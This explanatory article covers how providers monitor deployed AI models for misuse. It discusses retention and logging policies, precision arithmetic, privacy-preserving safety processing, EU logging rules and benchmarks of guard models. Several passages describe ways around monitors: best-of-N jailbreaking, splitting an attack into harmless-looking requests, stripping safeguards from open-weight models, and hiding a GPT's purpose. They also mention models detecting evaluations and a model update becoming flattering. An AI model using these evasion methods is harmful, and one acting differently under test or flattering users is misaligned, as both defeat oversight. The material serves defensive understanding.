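# Monitoring deployed machine-learning systems for misuse and for what they learn from feedback

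## What monitoring after release has to do

Monitoring a deployed machine-learning system means tracking how people use it and how it changes. These systems include chatbots and other language models, recommenders, image classifiers, and the software that some police forces use to decide where to patrol. One concern is misuse, which means using a system to cause harm or in ways that break the provider's rules on harmful use. The other is that a system that keeps learning from its users may learn the wrong things.

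NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences, requires a checklist with every submitted paper. Its guidelines suggest five mitigations that authors might discuss if their work could do harm: gated release of models, defences published along with attacks, ways to monitor misuse, ways to monitor how a system learns from feedback over time, and more efficient and accessible machine learning. The checklist dates from 2021. In 2020 the conference had required a separate statement of broader impact, and the programme chairs Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues explained in *Introducing the NeurIPS 2021 Paper Checklist* (2021) that authors wanted more guidance and more flexibility. The five mitigations appear in the 2024 version, which *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant* (2024) reprints in full, and they were still there in April 2026.

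ACL Rolling Review, a peer-review service for research on language processing, has almost the same list in its checklist, except that it invites authors to cite earlier work on such mitigations. Neither body rejects a paper merely for answering "no". *Examining Responsibility and Deliberation in AI Impact Statements and Ethics Reviews* (Liu, Nanayakkara and colleagues, 2022) found a proposed mitigation in only 11% of the 231 impact statements it covered.

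Two of the five mitigations are forms of monitoring, and a third, publishing defences along with attacks, matters to the people who run monitors. Monitoring misuse means finding harmful use of a deployed system and responding to it. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a plan from Google DeepMind, defines it as detecting attempts to access a dangerous capability and responding so that the person cannot do severe harm with it. For detection, the plan lists classifiers that output a probability of harm, readings of the model's internal activations, and manual audits of outputs. It covers only harm on a scale that threatens humanity, but providers also look for a good deal of more ordinary misuse, such as spam.

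Developers have to monitor feedback loops, in which a system's outputs shape the data it later learns from. A recommender that trains on clicks can collect clicks only on the items it showed. A language model that trains on users' ratings may become more flattering if users reward flattery. These problems can arise without anyone intending harm, so searching for bad actors would not reveal them. The developer has to compare the system's current behaviour with its earlier behaviour and work out whether feedback caused any change.

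The request to provide defences with attacks applies to people who publish research. A paper that shows how to get past a filter gives the method to everyone who reads it, but it can reduce the harm by also showing how to stop the attack. Its readers include the people who run monitors, who need the defence at least as soon as others get the attack. Gated release, which limits who may use a model, matters for monitoring mostly because whoever grants access to the model can usually also monitor how it is used.

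### Why testing before release is not enough

A developer can test a model at length and still guess wrong about what people will do with it, as OpenAI found early on. In June 2020 the company began offering its language model GPT-3 to outside programmers through an API, which lets a program send text to the model and get text back. OpenAI had studied malicious use since 2018 and paid particular attention to influence operations, which are covert campaigns to sway opinion. It designed its usage rules and detection tools around the dangers it expected, such as misleading political text from GPT-3 and malicious software from Codex, a related model that writes code.

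OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) reports that the company had detected and stopped hundreds of actors misusing its model for purposes well beyond disinformation. Some used it to write spam for dubious medical products, and others had it play out racist fantasies. OpenAI had not foreseen some of these uses and had underestimated how common others would be. It had also capped the length of the model's outputs, because people in earlier influence operations had written long misleading texts by hand. A pilot study then showed that the cap had little effect on policy violations, and the company came to believe that short posts boosting misleading content could be the greater risk.

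Existing benchmarks did not prepare OpenAI for the misuse it saw after release. Some measured one narrow problem, such as gender bias about occupations, while others grouped every kind of harm as "toxicity". Some used multiple-choice questions, although customers used the model for writing. OpenAI also found that test prompts differed in style from real ones, and that the benchmarks omitted some kinds of output, such as erotic content, that were associated with misuse in practice. It eventually built its own classifiers, which it also used to filter the training data of later models.

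This is OpenAI's account of its own work. It gives no count more exact than "hundreds" and covers only the misuse that OpenAI caught. Tools built to find political text and malware presumably found those more easily than other kinds of misuse. The surprise is more believable because so much else was found anyway. The account does not show how common each kind of misuse was, and OpenAI itself asked which incidents it might still be failing to detect.

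Models have changed a great deal since 2022, but testing still has limits. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, reviewed 87 papers and held three workshops for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. They point out that testers mostly work in controlled settings, which cannot reproduce the variety of real use. The same input can also produce different outputs, so a model that passes a test once may fail it later. Some models have detected that they were being evaluated, so they may behave differently in tests. Shah and colleagues also note that a developer can try to misuse its own model before release, but a real attacker may put in much more effort.

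Organisations seem unevenly prepared to make up for this after release. Rao and colleagues divide monitoring into six categories. Misuse falls under security, drift (a change over time in a system's inputs or behaviour) under functionality, and feedback loops between people and systems under human factors. Workshop participants thought researchers had paid too little attention to feedback loops. They also reported that many organisations do not check for violations of their terms of service. These impressions come from notes of what anonymous participants said, so they indicate where practitioners see gaps but not how large the gaps are.

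### Who can see use

A monitor is a program or person that reviews how a system is used and flags what looks harmful. For language models, it usually reviews exchanges, each made up of one request and its response. Who can read an exchange depends on whose computers run the model and what the contracts permit.

Monitoring is simplest when a developer runs its own model, as OpenAI did with GPT-3, because every exchange passes through the developer's machines. The developer's view is still partial, since its customer is often another business that has built a product on the model, and the people typing the requests are that business's users.

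Many businesses buy access from a cloud company instead, in which case the model's developer may see none of the traffic. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, sells access to other companies' models through a service called Bedrock. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, AWS keeps all traffic for Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, two Anthropic models, for up to 30 days for automated checks, with a temporary exception for some customers. AWS staff may read what a classifier has flagged. Anthropic receives none of this content, although it requires the human review as a condition of access to the models, according to AWS's *Data retention*. Microsoft also does the abuse monitoring for the OpenAI models on its Azure cloud, and OpenAI has no access to prompts or outputs there.

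The roles are reversed when customers use Claude through Microsoft's cloud. Anthropic runs the model, and *Claude in Microsoft Foundry* lists content flagged by Anthropic's safety systems among the material Anthropic retains for its own review. If a person sends some requests to Claude through Amazon and others through Microsoft, the records are therefore split between AWS and Anthropic, and neither company can see all of the person's requests from its own records.

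A business that builds on a model can know things that the developer and host cannot, such as who its users are, what they did before and after a request, and what happened to the output. AWS holds such a business responsible for what its end users enter, and may ask it for information when automated checks suggest a violation. But the business may not monitor its users. A developer learns how people use its model downstream only if such a business monitors use, or hears about it, and passes the information on. Privacy commitments to corporate customers, one of the obstacles Rao and colleagues collected from earlier work, can prevent this.

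There may be nobody monitoring an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download. One workshop participant called these models ["harder to monitor and impossible to retract"](Rao and colleagues). Partnership on AI (2024), a non-profit that brings together companies and civil-society groups, observes that many such models run on relatively inexpensive local hardware, and that people can remove the original safeguards by training the model further. When a model runs locally, the exchanges need never leave the user's machine.

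A company that hosts a copy of an open-weight model could still monitor how that copy is used, though AWS, which stores flagged traffic from OpenAI's other models, exempts the open-weight ones. Without such monitoring, the only evidence of misuse is its visible results, such as spam.

### How often a flag is right

A monitor flags an exchange to mark it as needing action or review. Recall is the share of harmful exchanges that the monitor flags. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless exchanges that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged exchanges that are harmful. All three depend on the monitor, but precision also depends on the base rate, which is the share of all exchanges that are harmful.

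Many automatic monitors score each exchange and flag those that reach a threshold chosen by the operator. A lower threshold flags more of the harmful exchanges but also more of the harmless ones.

An example with invented numbers shows how these measures interact. Suppose a provider handles 10 million exchanges a day and 100 of them are harmful, a base rate of one in 100,000. Its monitor has a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 0.05%, so it wrongly flags one harmless exchange in 2,000.

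| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless | about 5,000 | about 9,994,900 | 9,999,900 |
| Total | about 5,090 | about 9,994,910 | 10,000,000 |

Of some 5,090 flags, 90 are right. Precision is 90 divided by 5,090, or about 1.8%. With recall *r*, false-positive rate *f* and base rate *b*, the general formula is:

precision = *rb* / (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*))

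When harm is rare, false flags far outnumber true ones, even if *f* is tiny. For half of this monitor's flags to be correct at the same recall, its false-positive rate would have to be about 0.0009%, about 55 times lower than its current rate.

The same monitor would have a precision above 99.9% on a test set in which half the exchanges were harmful. If 10,000 of the day's 10 million exchanges were harmful instead of 100, its precision would be about 64%. A precision figure therefore means little without the base rate. Overall accuracy is even less useful, since a monitor that never flagged anything would correctly classify 99.999% of the exchanges in the example.

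A higher threshold produces fewer false flags but lets more harmful exchanges through. Suppose it cuts the false-positive rate to 0.005% and recall to 60%. The provider now gets 60 true flags and about 500 false ones, a precision of nearly 11%, but it misses 40 harmful exchanges a day instead of 10. The better setting depends on how bad the missed cases are and how many flags the provider can check.

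A monitor with a precision of 1.8% is still useful. Reading 5,090 randomly chosen exchanges a day would turn up a harmful one about every 20 days, whereas 5,090 flagged ones contain 90. At two minutes each, checking the flagged exchanges takes about 170 hours, a day's work for 21 people, and a second automatic check could reduce that. But if every flag led to an account being closed, almost all of the closures would affect people who had done nothing wrong.

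For this reason, a flag normally starts a review. Microsoft may select a sample of a customer's prompts and outputs once its system finds signs of abuse. AI models review the sample by default, and human reviewers join them when necessary. A provider can sometimes act before a review, especially when the harm is grave or when a mistake would mean only one refused request for the user. AWS, for example, may immediately block a request if it detects apparent child sexual abuse material in an image, and may then store and review the image to check whether the detection was correct.

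## Deciding what to record, who keeps it and for how long

A provider can check an exchange as it happens and then discard it, but it needs a record to confirm a flag later or compare the exchange with other requests. Anyone who obtains that record can read the users' confidential text in it, so the provider has to decide what to record, who may look at it and when to delete it.

### What a log should hold

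A log is a series of records, usually one for each exchange. An AI agent carries out a task in many steps, so its log may need a record for each step. The table shows an invented record from a programming assistant that a business built on a language model.

| Field | Example | What an investigator can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Account | Organisation 4417, API key 3, end user 92c | Find everything else that the same customer, key or person sent |
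| Time | 12 November 2026, 03:14:07 UTC | Put events in order and compare them with a victim's account of an attack |
| Model version | Release of 2 November | Repeat the request on the same model, or check whether an update changed its behaviour |
| Prompt | Request to check 40 network addresses for outdated software | Judge what the user wanted |
| Output | List of nine machines with outdated software | Judge how much help the user got |
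| Tool calls | Network scan of 40 addresses, completed | See what the model did outside the conversation |
| Monitor scores | Hacking 0.71 (monitor version 12, threshold 0.80) | See why the monitor raised no flag, and whether a newer one would |
| Action taken | None | Check whether the provider treated similar cases alike |

This record alone does not show whether the user did anything wrong, since companies often scan their own machines for outdated software. An investigator could use the account to find out whether the customer owns the 40 addresses. If nobody had used the API key at night before, someone might have stolen it. If the provider later lowers its threshold to 0.70, a search of the stored scores will find this exchange and others like it.

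An investigator needs the model's output to tell whether the model helped or refused. If the log omits tool calls, which are the model's commands to other software, the investigator may see an ordinary conversation and miss the attack that followed from it. Logs often lack the end user's identity, because a business customer may pass on only a code for each of its users, or nothing at all.

Some monitoring needs very little text. The Alan Turing Institute's *API Usage Pattern Monitoring* describes methods that track how fast requests arrive, what patterns they form and how the mix of inputs changes. These methods can reveal misuse such as someone probing a bank's fraud detector to find out what it lets through. The institute warns that false-positive rates are often 20–40%, but does not make clear whether that is a share of harmless traffic or of alerts. Either way, an investigator who has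 only the pattern will struggle to tell an attacker from an unusual customer.

Storage costs vary widely. Ten million exchanges a day at five kilobytes each come to about 1.5 terabytes over 30 days, which fits on a single hard disk. Agents that read whole code repositories produce far more data, and the Alan Turing Institute mentions petabytes (thousands of terabytes) for busy services. For ordinary text, though, privacy limits what a provider can keep much more than cost does.

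The same fields suit other kinds of system with small changes. For a recommender, the output field needs to list every item shown, including those nobody clicked. Otherwise the developer cannot tell an item people disliked from one they never saw.

### What large providers keep

By default, OpenAI logs all use of its API to look for abuse and keeps the logs for up to 30 days. It may keep them longer if the law requires it or if doing so is reasonably necessary to protect its services or other people from harm. The logs may contain prompts, responses and the results of OpenAI's classifiers.

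OpenAI lets approved customers keep their text out of its abuse logs in two ways. Modified Abuse Monitoring removes the text from the logs but still lets the customer use features that store data. The stricter option is zero data retention, under which a provider keeps no prompts or outputs after answering. OpenAI's version removes text from the abuse logs and turns off some other storage, but features such as saved conversations and uploaded files may still store data if the customer uses them. Under both arrangements, the customer becomes responsible for making sure its users follow OpenAI's rules, and OpenAI still keeps images that a classifier marks as possible child sexual abuse material so that people can check them.

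Google takes a narrower approach with its own language models. Under the terms in Google Cloud's *Abuse monitoring*, as of August 2025, Google may log a customer's prompts only after a classifier detects suspicious activity that needs investigation. It can keep them for up to 30 days, and authorised employees may assess them. Google may then ask the customer for an explanation, and may suspend access if the customer does not deal with the problem. Customers who pay by invoice are exempt from this logging. Others can apply for an exemption, and if Google approves, it stores none of their prompts.

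Anthropic has the strictest rule, but only for its most capable models. *Covered Models* lists the Claude Fable and Claude Mythos models from version 5 to 5.2, and Anthropic requires all prompts and outputs from these models to be stored for at least 30 days. According to *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, no employee can read them by default. Once an automated system flags something, a small group of approved reviewers may look, and a tamper-proof log records each access. Anthropic can keep flagged content for up to two years, according to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies*.

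| Service | What is stored | For how long | Who may read it | Ways out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI API, standard terms | Prompts, responses and classifier results | Up to 30 days, with exceptions | OpenAI, including human reviewers | Modified Abuse Monitoring or zero data retention, with approval |
| Google's models, Google Cloud terms of August 2025 | Prompts, after a classifier finds them suspicious | Up to 30 days | Authorised Google employees | Automatic for invoiced customers; others apply |
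| Fable and Mythos models, direct from Anthropic | All prompts and outputs | At least 30 days | Approved reviewers, usually after a flag | Temporary zero data retention on Fable for eligible customers |

The choice between keeping every exchange and keeping only those a classifier has flagged matters most for the harmful exchanges that the classifier missed. The monitor in the earlier example misses 10 a day. If the provider stores only flagged exchanges, it loses those 10. If it stores everything, it has 30 days to find them, perhaps through a better monitor or a complaint from a victim, but it also has to store nearly 10 million harmless exchanges every day.

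Thirty days may also be too short. If a company discovers a break-in after six weeks and reports it to the provider, the provider may already have deleted the attacker's requests, unless it had flagged them. None of these providers has published evidence that keeping requests for 30 days lets it catch much more misuse than keeping them for a week would, or much less than keeping them for 90 days would.

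### The dispute over Anthropic's 30-day rule

Anthropic introduced its rule on 9 June 2026, along with Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable has extra safeguards and is open to everyone, while Mythos is for approved partners. *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* (2026), by the technology advisory firm Forrester, pointed out that the rule overrode zero-retention agreements customers had already negotiated, and that customers who wanted the new models could not opt out.

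Anthropic argued that some attacks can be detected only by looking across many requests. In best-of-N jailbreaking, for example, an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request, hoping that one gets through. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 300 attempts succeeds is about 95%. A monitor that keeps records of past requests can link these attempts to the same person, but one that discards each request after checking it treats them as 300 separate events, most of them refusals. Anthropic also gave the examples of espionage by governments and data extortion, which can be spread over many requests.

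According to Forrester, Anthropic also wanted the data to find new kinds of jailbreak and to reduce false flags. The company promised not to train models on the data. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* later added that some misuse had involved stolen credentials, where a criminal uses a business's own account. In such cases, monitoring protects the customer as well as everyone else.

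Many businesses still refused to accept the retention rule. Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, reported that banks, hospitals and law firms were among those that could not adopt the models, and that Microsoft restricted its own staff's use of them. The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests AI systems on private puzzles, declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because it did not want to expose its questions. In an August risk report, Anthropic acknowledged that the rule would be unpopular with customers used to zero retention, and that the company could lose business if its rivals did not adopt the same rule.

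OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), published on 19 August, promised that eligible business customers could use the company's most advanced models while keeping zero data retention. OpenAI also previewed Private Safety Processing, a system that looks for patterns across requests. It agreed with Anthropic that checking single exchanges was not enough, but it objected to giving the provider's staff access to the stored text.

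Bloomberg reported the next day that Anthropic would soften its rule, and in early September the company announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which lets a customer keep the stored conversations in its own cloud account, where Anthropic's automated systems can search them. Willing called the change a reversal, and it largely was for the customers who had objected most. The conversations are still kept for 30 days, but customers can now hold the record themselves.

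Anthropic was still phasing in the new arrangement in November, when it added Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 to the list of covered models. Until the arrangement is ready, eligible customers may use the Fable models with zero retention for internal business applications. Anthropic may withdraw this permission, including in response to misuse, and its real-time classifiers still check all the traffic. The June rule applies to everyone else. A business with zero retention can turn on storage for one part of its account, called a workspace, without changing the rest. If it tries to use a covered model from a workspace without storage or special permission, it gets an error, according to Anthropic's *Turn on data retention for a Workspace*.

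The argument was almost entirely about business customers, because people who use a chatbot at home had no zero-retention contracts to defend. Anthropic already kept conversations from its consumer plans, and OpenAI does not offer zero retention on the Free, Go, Plus or Pro versions of ChatGPT, as Channel Insider's *OpenAI Challenges Anthropic’s Data Retention Approach With a Privacy-Focused Alternative* notes.

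### How a provider can search text that it does not hold

OpenAI began offering Private Safety Processing to API customers in phases on 22 September. *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, by the consultancy Convective, describes the steps based on OpenAI's instructions for customers. First, a classifier flags an exchange or a sampling rule selects it. The system then encrypts the prompt and response and writes them to the customer's own cloud storage, where they stay for 30 days. The customer must not set its storage to delete them sooner. OpenAI keeps an index of where each record is, but no copy of the record. If the customer also manages its own encryption keys, OpenAI's key alone cannot open the record.

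Automated systems then look for patterns across the stored exchanges. If they find one, the customer receives the full alert, while OpenAI sees only its category and severity. OpenAI can use these to decide whether to act against the account. The customer investigates with its own records and may choose to share some of them with OpenAI, for example to appeal.

Anthropic's system is similar. A customer can store the data in its own Amazon, Microsoft or Google cloud account and control the encryption keys. Anthropic's software examines a rolling window of traffic for signs of serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons, or use of stolen credentials. It sends flags directly to the customer's staff, who review them, so no Anthropic employee has to. A customer can choose its own storage, its own keys and fully automated review independently of one another. Anthropic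 does not charge for any of them, although the cloud company bills for storage.

In both designs, the provider's staff can no longer read an exchange to check whether a flag is right, as they could under ordinary retention. Anthropic agrees that human review helps confirm real misuse and clear false flags, but it found that many customers wanted their own employees to do the reviewing. This makes sense for a bank whose credentials someone has stolen, since the bank wants to catch the thief. It works much less well if the customer is the one misusing the model, because the customer would then receive the evidence against itself and learn that its misuse had been noticed.

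If OpenAI has serious concerns about how a customer uses particular models, it can refuse or end ordinary zero retention for those models after giving written notice. Under what OpenAI calls Private Retention, it stores encrypted text on its own systems but excludes it from human review, unless the law requires otherwise. Under Safety Retention, which it reserves for cases where it reasonably needs to investigate or prevent severe harm, its staff may read the exchanges that classifiers flag.

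A monitor can also miss a pattern if the system stores too little, because it cannot connect requests that were not stored. As Convective describes it, Private Safety Processing stores exchanges that a classifier refers and a sample of the rest. Suppose an attacker splits a job into ten requests that all look harmless, so the classifier refers none of them, and the system stores a random 1% of such requests. The chance that it stores at least two of the ten, the minimum needed to connect any of them, is about 0.4%. The 1% is invented, and OpenAI may sample more cleverly than this.

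Attacks spread over several organisations are harder to detect if each organisation holds its own records under its own keys. Somebody has to combine the signals, and if those contain only a category and a severity score, there is little to match. The provider also loses examples it could have used to study new jailbreaks and improve its classifiers.

Customers have to trust software that they did not write. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* notes that a company's systems may still be able to read data that its employees cannot see, because software has to decrypt text to scan it. When that comparison appeared, neither company had published an independent audit of its design. OpenAI has since released a technical white paper. Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst quoted in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), thought the design entirely feasible but hard to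 verify. He also observed that under zero retention, the work of investigating still has to be done, but by the customer.

Hardware could provide some of that verification. Confidential computing keeps data encrypted in memory so that even the machine's operator cannot read it, and remote attestation lets an outsider check which software the machine is running. In *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, who leads the OpenAI team that builds this kind of infrastructure, argues that such tools can give stronger guarantees than a written policy. Tetali lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the challenges. After an update, a customer who checked the previous version of the software has to check the new one too.

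### What European law requires

For some systems, the law partly determines how long logs must be kept. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires logging for "high-risk" systems. These include many systems for hiring, credit scoring, border control and law enforcement, and AI used as a safety component in certain regulated products, such as medical devices. A general chatbot does not count as high-risk merely because somebody could misuse it.

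Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The records must help people identify when the system may present a risk or when someone has substantially modified it. They must also help the provider monitor the system after sale and let the organisation using it follow how it operates. The article is most specific about remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a police database. For these systems, the log must contain at least the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the identities of the people who verified the result.

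Article 19 requires providers to keep the automatic logs under their control. The retention period must suit the system's purpose and last at least six months, unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise. Article 26 sets the same minimum for deployers, the organisations that use the system.

These duties are mainly meant to make a system's own behaviour traceable. They do not oblige a model's provider to store every prompt in case it later turns out to be part of an attack. A business that relies on its provider's logs can therefore fail to meet its own duties. For example, a company that turns a language model into a hiring tool may need six months of records, but its model provider may delete everything after 30 days or, under zero retention, keep nothing, so the company would have to keep its own log.

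The original timetable applied these duties from 2 August 2026 to systems in the listed areas, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2027 to AI in regulated products. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed an amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, that would postpone these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. Data Privacy and Security Insider reported in May 2026 that the amendment was still awaiting approval. Unless it became law before August 2026, the duties already apply to systems in the listed areas.

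### The privacy case against keeping records

The simplest argument against retention is that nobody can steal, leak or demand a record that does not exist. An announcement on the Cloud Security Alliance's site of OpenPCC, a standard for private cloud computing, says that a company that wants to guarantee the safety of users' prompts must not store them. It adds that users should be anonymous, because the timing of their requests and their payments can identify them even when the text is hidden.

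A court can override a company's promise to delete data. In 2025, in the New York Times's copyright suit against OpenAI, a court ordered the company to keep chat logs that it had promised to delete after 30 days, including some that users had erased themselves. OpenAI said the order did not affect customers with zero retention, because it had never held their data.

Retention also affects a very large number of people to catch a few. In the earlier example, 99.999% of the stored exchanges are harmless. Some contain medical details or legal advice, and others contain secrets that a lawyer or doctor has no right to share with an outside company. Those clients or patients may never have used the model or agreed to its terms. Meanwhile, a determined attacker can switch to a model that keeps no logs, leaving the provider with everyone else's records.

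The provider also decides what counts as suspicious. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had disclosed its exact criteria when *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* appeared, and a company can change them after a customer depends on its model. Customers with negotiated contracts found in June 2026 that a new model came with new terms. Records kept for safety might also later serve other purposes, because others will want to use a large store of private text once it exists. Forrester raised the possibility of government access, because the 30-day window matched a period in a White House order on sharing new models with the government before release. That match is weak evidence, since the order concerns models and not customers' prompts.

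Supporters of retention reply that some serious attacks cannot be detected without stored records, and that the victims of those attacks have rights too. They also point out that access is limited, since under Anthropic's rule most text is deleted after 30 days without anyone having read it, and reviewers cannot hide that they have looked. Businesses already monitor their employees' computer use for similar reasons, and the banks that helped design Enterprise Frontier Safeguards wanted better monitoring of their AI agents.

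The reply about memory is strong, but it supports less than Anthropic first asked for. It establishes that something must be stored for a while, but not that the provider has to store it, and both companies have now built systems in which the customer does. Limits on access protect the logs better from curious staff than from a court order, because a company can set rules for its employees but can't prevent a judge from ordering disclosure. Having customers store the logs may help protect them from court orders, though it is unclear whether a court could still obtain them in a suit against the AI company.

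The argument lacks a measure of the benefit. Anthropic has described the kinds of misuse it hopes to find and reports "substantial evidence" of attempts, but it has not said how many cases it found only because it had kept 30 days of traffic. Customers could use that number to judge whether the protection was worth the exposure.

### Models that anyone can download

All of these arrangements depend on a company that runs the model and could record its use, and with an open-weight model there may be no such company. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) explains that a developer can release filters and monitors with the model, but a user who has the model can easily switch them off. People have already shared thousands of text models that they trained further to disable the safeguards.

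The developer of an open-weight model cannot take it back either. When OpenAI found in April 2025 that an update had made GPT-4o excessively flattering, it restored the previous version. It could not do this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than three million times a month. If somebody discovers a dangerous use of such a model, the developer can stop distributing it, but existing copies will keep working.

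One response is to delay releasing the weights. In a staged release, the developer first offers the model through its own servers, where it can log use, and publishes the weights later. Casper and colleagues note that this gives the developer a chance to notice unexpected uses and change its safeguards or plans. After the weights are published, the developer can no longer see use directly. However, people with harmful plans may wait until they can download the weights, so a trial that reveals little misuse is only weak evidence that the open version will be safe.

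After a model's release, companies that host copies for customers can keep the same kinds of logs as any other provider, and can close accounts. Sites that distribute models can instead see who uploads an altered version, what its description says and how often people download it. Casper and colleagues also recommend research on provenance, which means tracing a model or its output back to the original release. An investigator who finds a harmful tool could then learn which model it came from, even without usage records.

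Incident databases, such as the AI Incident Database, collect public reports of harm that AI systems have caused. Because the reports come from victims, journalists or police, they can reveal a kind of misuse that no log would show. They are a poor guide to how common that misuse is, because most misuse never reaches the news and a victim of fraud may not know that the criminal used AI, let alone which model.

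Outsiders can also search for publicly offered tools built for misuse. Xinyue Shen and colleagues did this on a large scale in *GPTracker* (2025), a study of the GPT Store, where OpenAI's users share customised versions of ChatGPT called GPTs. A GPT may include special instructions, files or connections to outside services. Their system repeatedly collected the store's listings and automatically conversed with some of the GPTs. A language model scored the collected material, and people reviewed the results.

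In eight months the system collected 755,297 GPTs, and the researchers identified 2,051 of them, about one in 370, as misused, across ten categories of forbidden use. Some builders had got past OpenAI's checks by leaving the real purpose out of the description, and others by connecting the GPT to outside services or sending users to another website. Builders who hid their purpose well enough would have escaped the researchers too, so the true number is probably higher. The researchers also could not tell from the crawl whether a GPT had one user or thousands, or whether anyone had used it to do harm.

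OpenAI runs these GPTs on its own servers and could answer those questions from its logs. For an altered open-weight model, such logs may not exist. Researchers can similarly crawl the sites that distribute these models to find ones advertised as lacking safeguards, but often the closest they can get to measuring use is counting downloads.

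## Screening each exchange automatically

A provider can't pay people to read millions of exchanges a day, so software has to do the first screening. The cheapest monitors look up a file in a list or do a small calculation on numbers the model has already produced. The most expensive use a second language model to read the whole exchange. Large providers combine several kinds, partly to save money and partly because different monitors make different mistakes.

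### File lists and trained classifiers

Some illegal material, especially images of child sexual abuse, circulates for years as copies of the same files. Child-protection organisations keep lists of hashes, which are short digital fingerprints, of images that people have reviewed. A provider checks the hash of each uploaded image against the list. An ordinary hash changes completely if a single pixel changes, so providers use perceptual hashes, such as Microsoft's PhotoDNA, which stay almost the same when someone resizes or compresses the image. This method needs no training, takes little computation and rarely produces a false match. But it can't find an image that nobody has reported yet, including any that an AI model has just generated. It hardly helps with text, because people can word the same request in many ways.

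To recognise new material, a provider can train a classifier, which reads a prompt, an output or both and gives a score for each kind of harm. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes the traditional method, in which people label thousands of examples as safe or unsafe under a written policy and the classifier learns to tell the two groups apart. The classifier is not given the policy, so it learns the rule only from what the unsafe examples have in common. If the policy changes, the developer has to retrain the classifier.

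These classifiers are fast and cheap to run, but they tend to miss harm that depends on context. In *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline*, a survey by authors at Google, Kath, Badhe and colleagues (2026) note that older classifiers may catch a particular insult but miss sarcasm or coded language. The labels can be unreliable too. In one project the survey covers, annotators agreed only moderately on whether subtly toxic statements were harmful.

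### Guard models and general models as judges

Many newer monitors are guard models, language models (usually small) that a developer has trained further to judge whether text is harmful. Some learn a fixed set of harm categories. Others, such as gpt-oss-safeguard, read a written policy along with the text. gpt-oss-safeguard writes out its reasoning and then gives a verdict. A gaming forum could give it rules about cheating and change them the next day without retraining the model. OpenAI had already used this approach in an internal tool, which it trained by rewarding verdicts that matched those of human experts.

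Writing out the reasoning takes time and computing power. In some recent launches, OpenAI used as much as 16% of its total compute for safety reasoning. For subjects such as biology and self-harm, it therefore uses small classifiers with high recall to pick out the relevant exchanges, and sends only those to the reasoning model. *AdaGuard* (2026) describes a guard model that learned when to skip the reasoning. It reasoned for only about a third of the policies and did about as well as a version that always reasoned. OpenAI also found that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still beat gpt-oss-safeguard, even though gpt-oss-safeguard reads the policy.

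A provider can also ask a general language model whether an exchange is harmful, without any special training. This is quick to set up and draws on the model's broad knowledge, but *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) points out that checking every exchange with a model as capable as the one being monitored could double the cost of the service. *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026) notes that the verdicts can also change with the wording of the instructions or the way an attacker frames the text.

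### Dedicated monitors against general models

Until 2025 there was little independent evidence on whether the monitors that companies sell or give away work better than a general model with a one-line instruction. Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn (2025) tested this in *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection* with a benchmark called BELLS. They collected 990 prompts, split equally among harmless, borderline and harmful, and made more than 5,000 others by rewriting these as jailbreaks, which are prompts disguised to try to get past a model's safeguards. They ran five dedicated monitors and six general models on the prompts.

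GPT-4 caught about 87% of the harmful requests, both plain and disguised, and flagged 1.5% of the harmless ones. LLM Guard, a dedicated monitor, caught about 80% of the disguised requests but almost none of the plain ones. The best dedicated monitor, NVIDIA's NeMo, was built on an older general model, GPT-3.5, and flagged 19% of harmless prompts. Some monitors had apparently learned to recognise jailbreak templates rather than harmful content. According to *The bitter lesson of misuse detection*, a post about the study, they flagged anything written in such a template, even a request for a hot chocolate recipe.

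The test was a little unfair to LLM Guard and another product, Prompt Guard, because their developers built them to detect jailbreaks, not harmful content in general. The researchers replied that a filter in real use has to handle both. They could not test the monitors that large AI companies use internally.

The result has not fully held up. In 2026 Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia (2026), in *BELLS-O*, a successor to the same benchmark, compared 33 monitors from 17 developers. On plain requests, the best dedicated monitors now matched the best general models and were typically about five times faster. General models kept their advantage on disguised requests, as some of the results show:

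| Monitor | Type | Requests | Harmful ones caught | Harmless ones flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | Dedicated | Plain | 94.9% | 0.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | General | Plain | 93.5% | 0.3% |
| Lakera Guard | Dedicated | Disguised | 95.3% | 81.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | General | Disguised | 90.5% | 15.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | General | Disguised | 86.4% | 12.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | General | Disguised | 77.7% | 14.4% |

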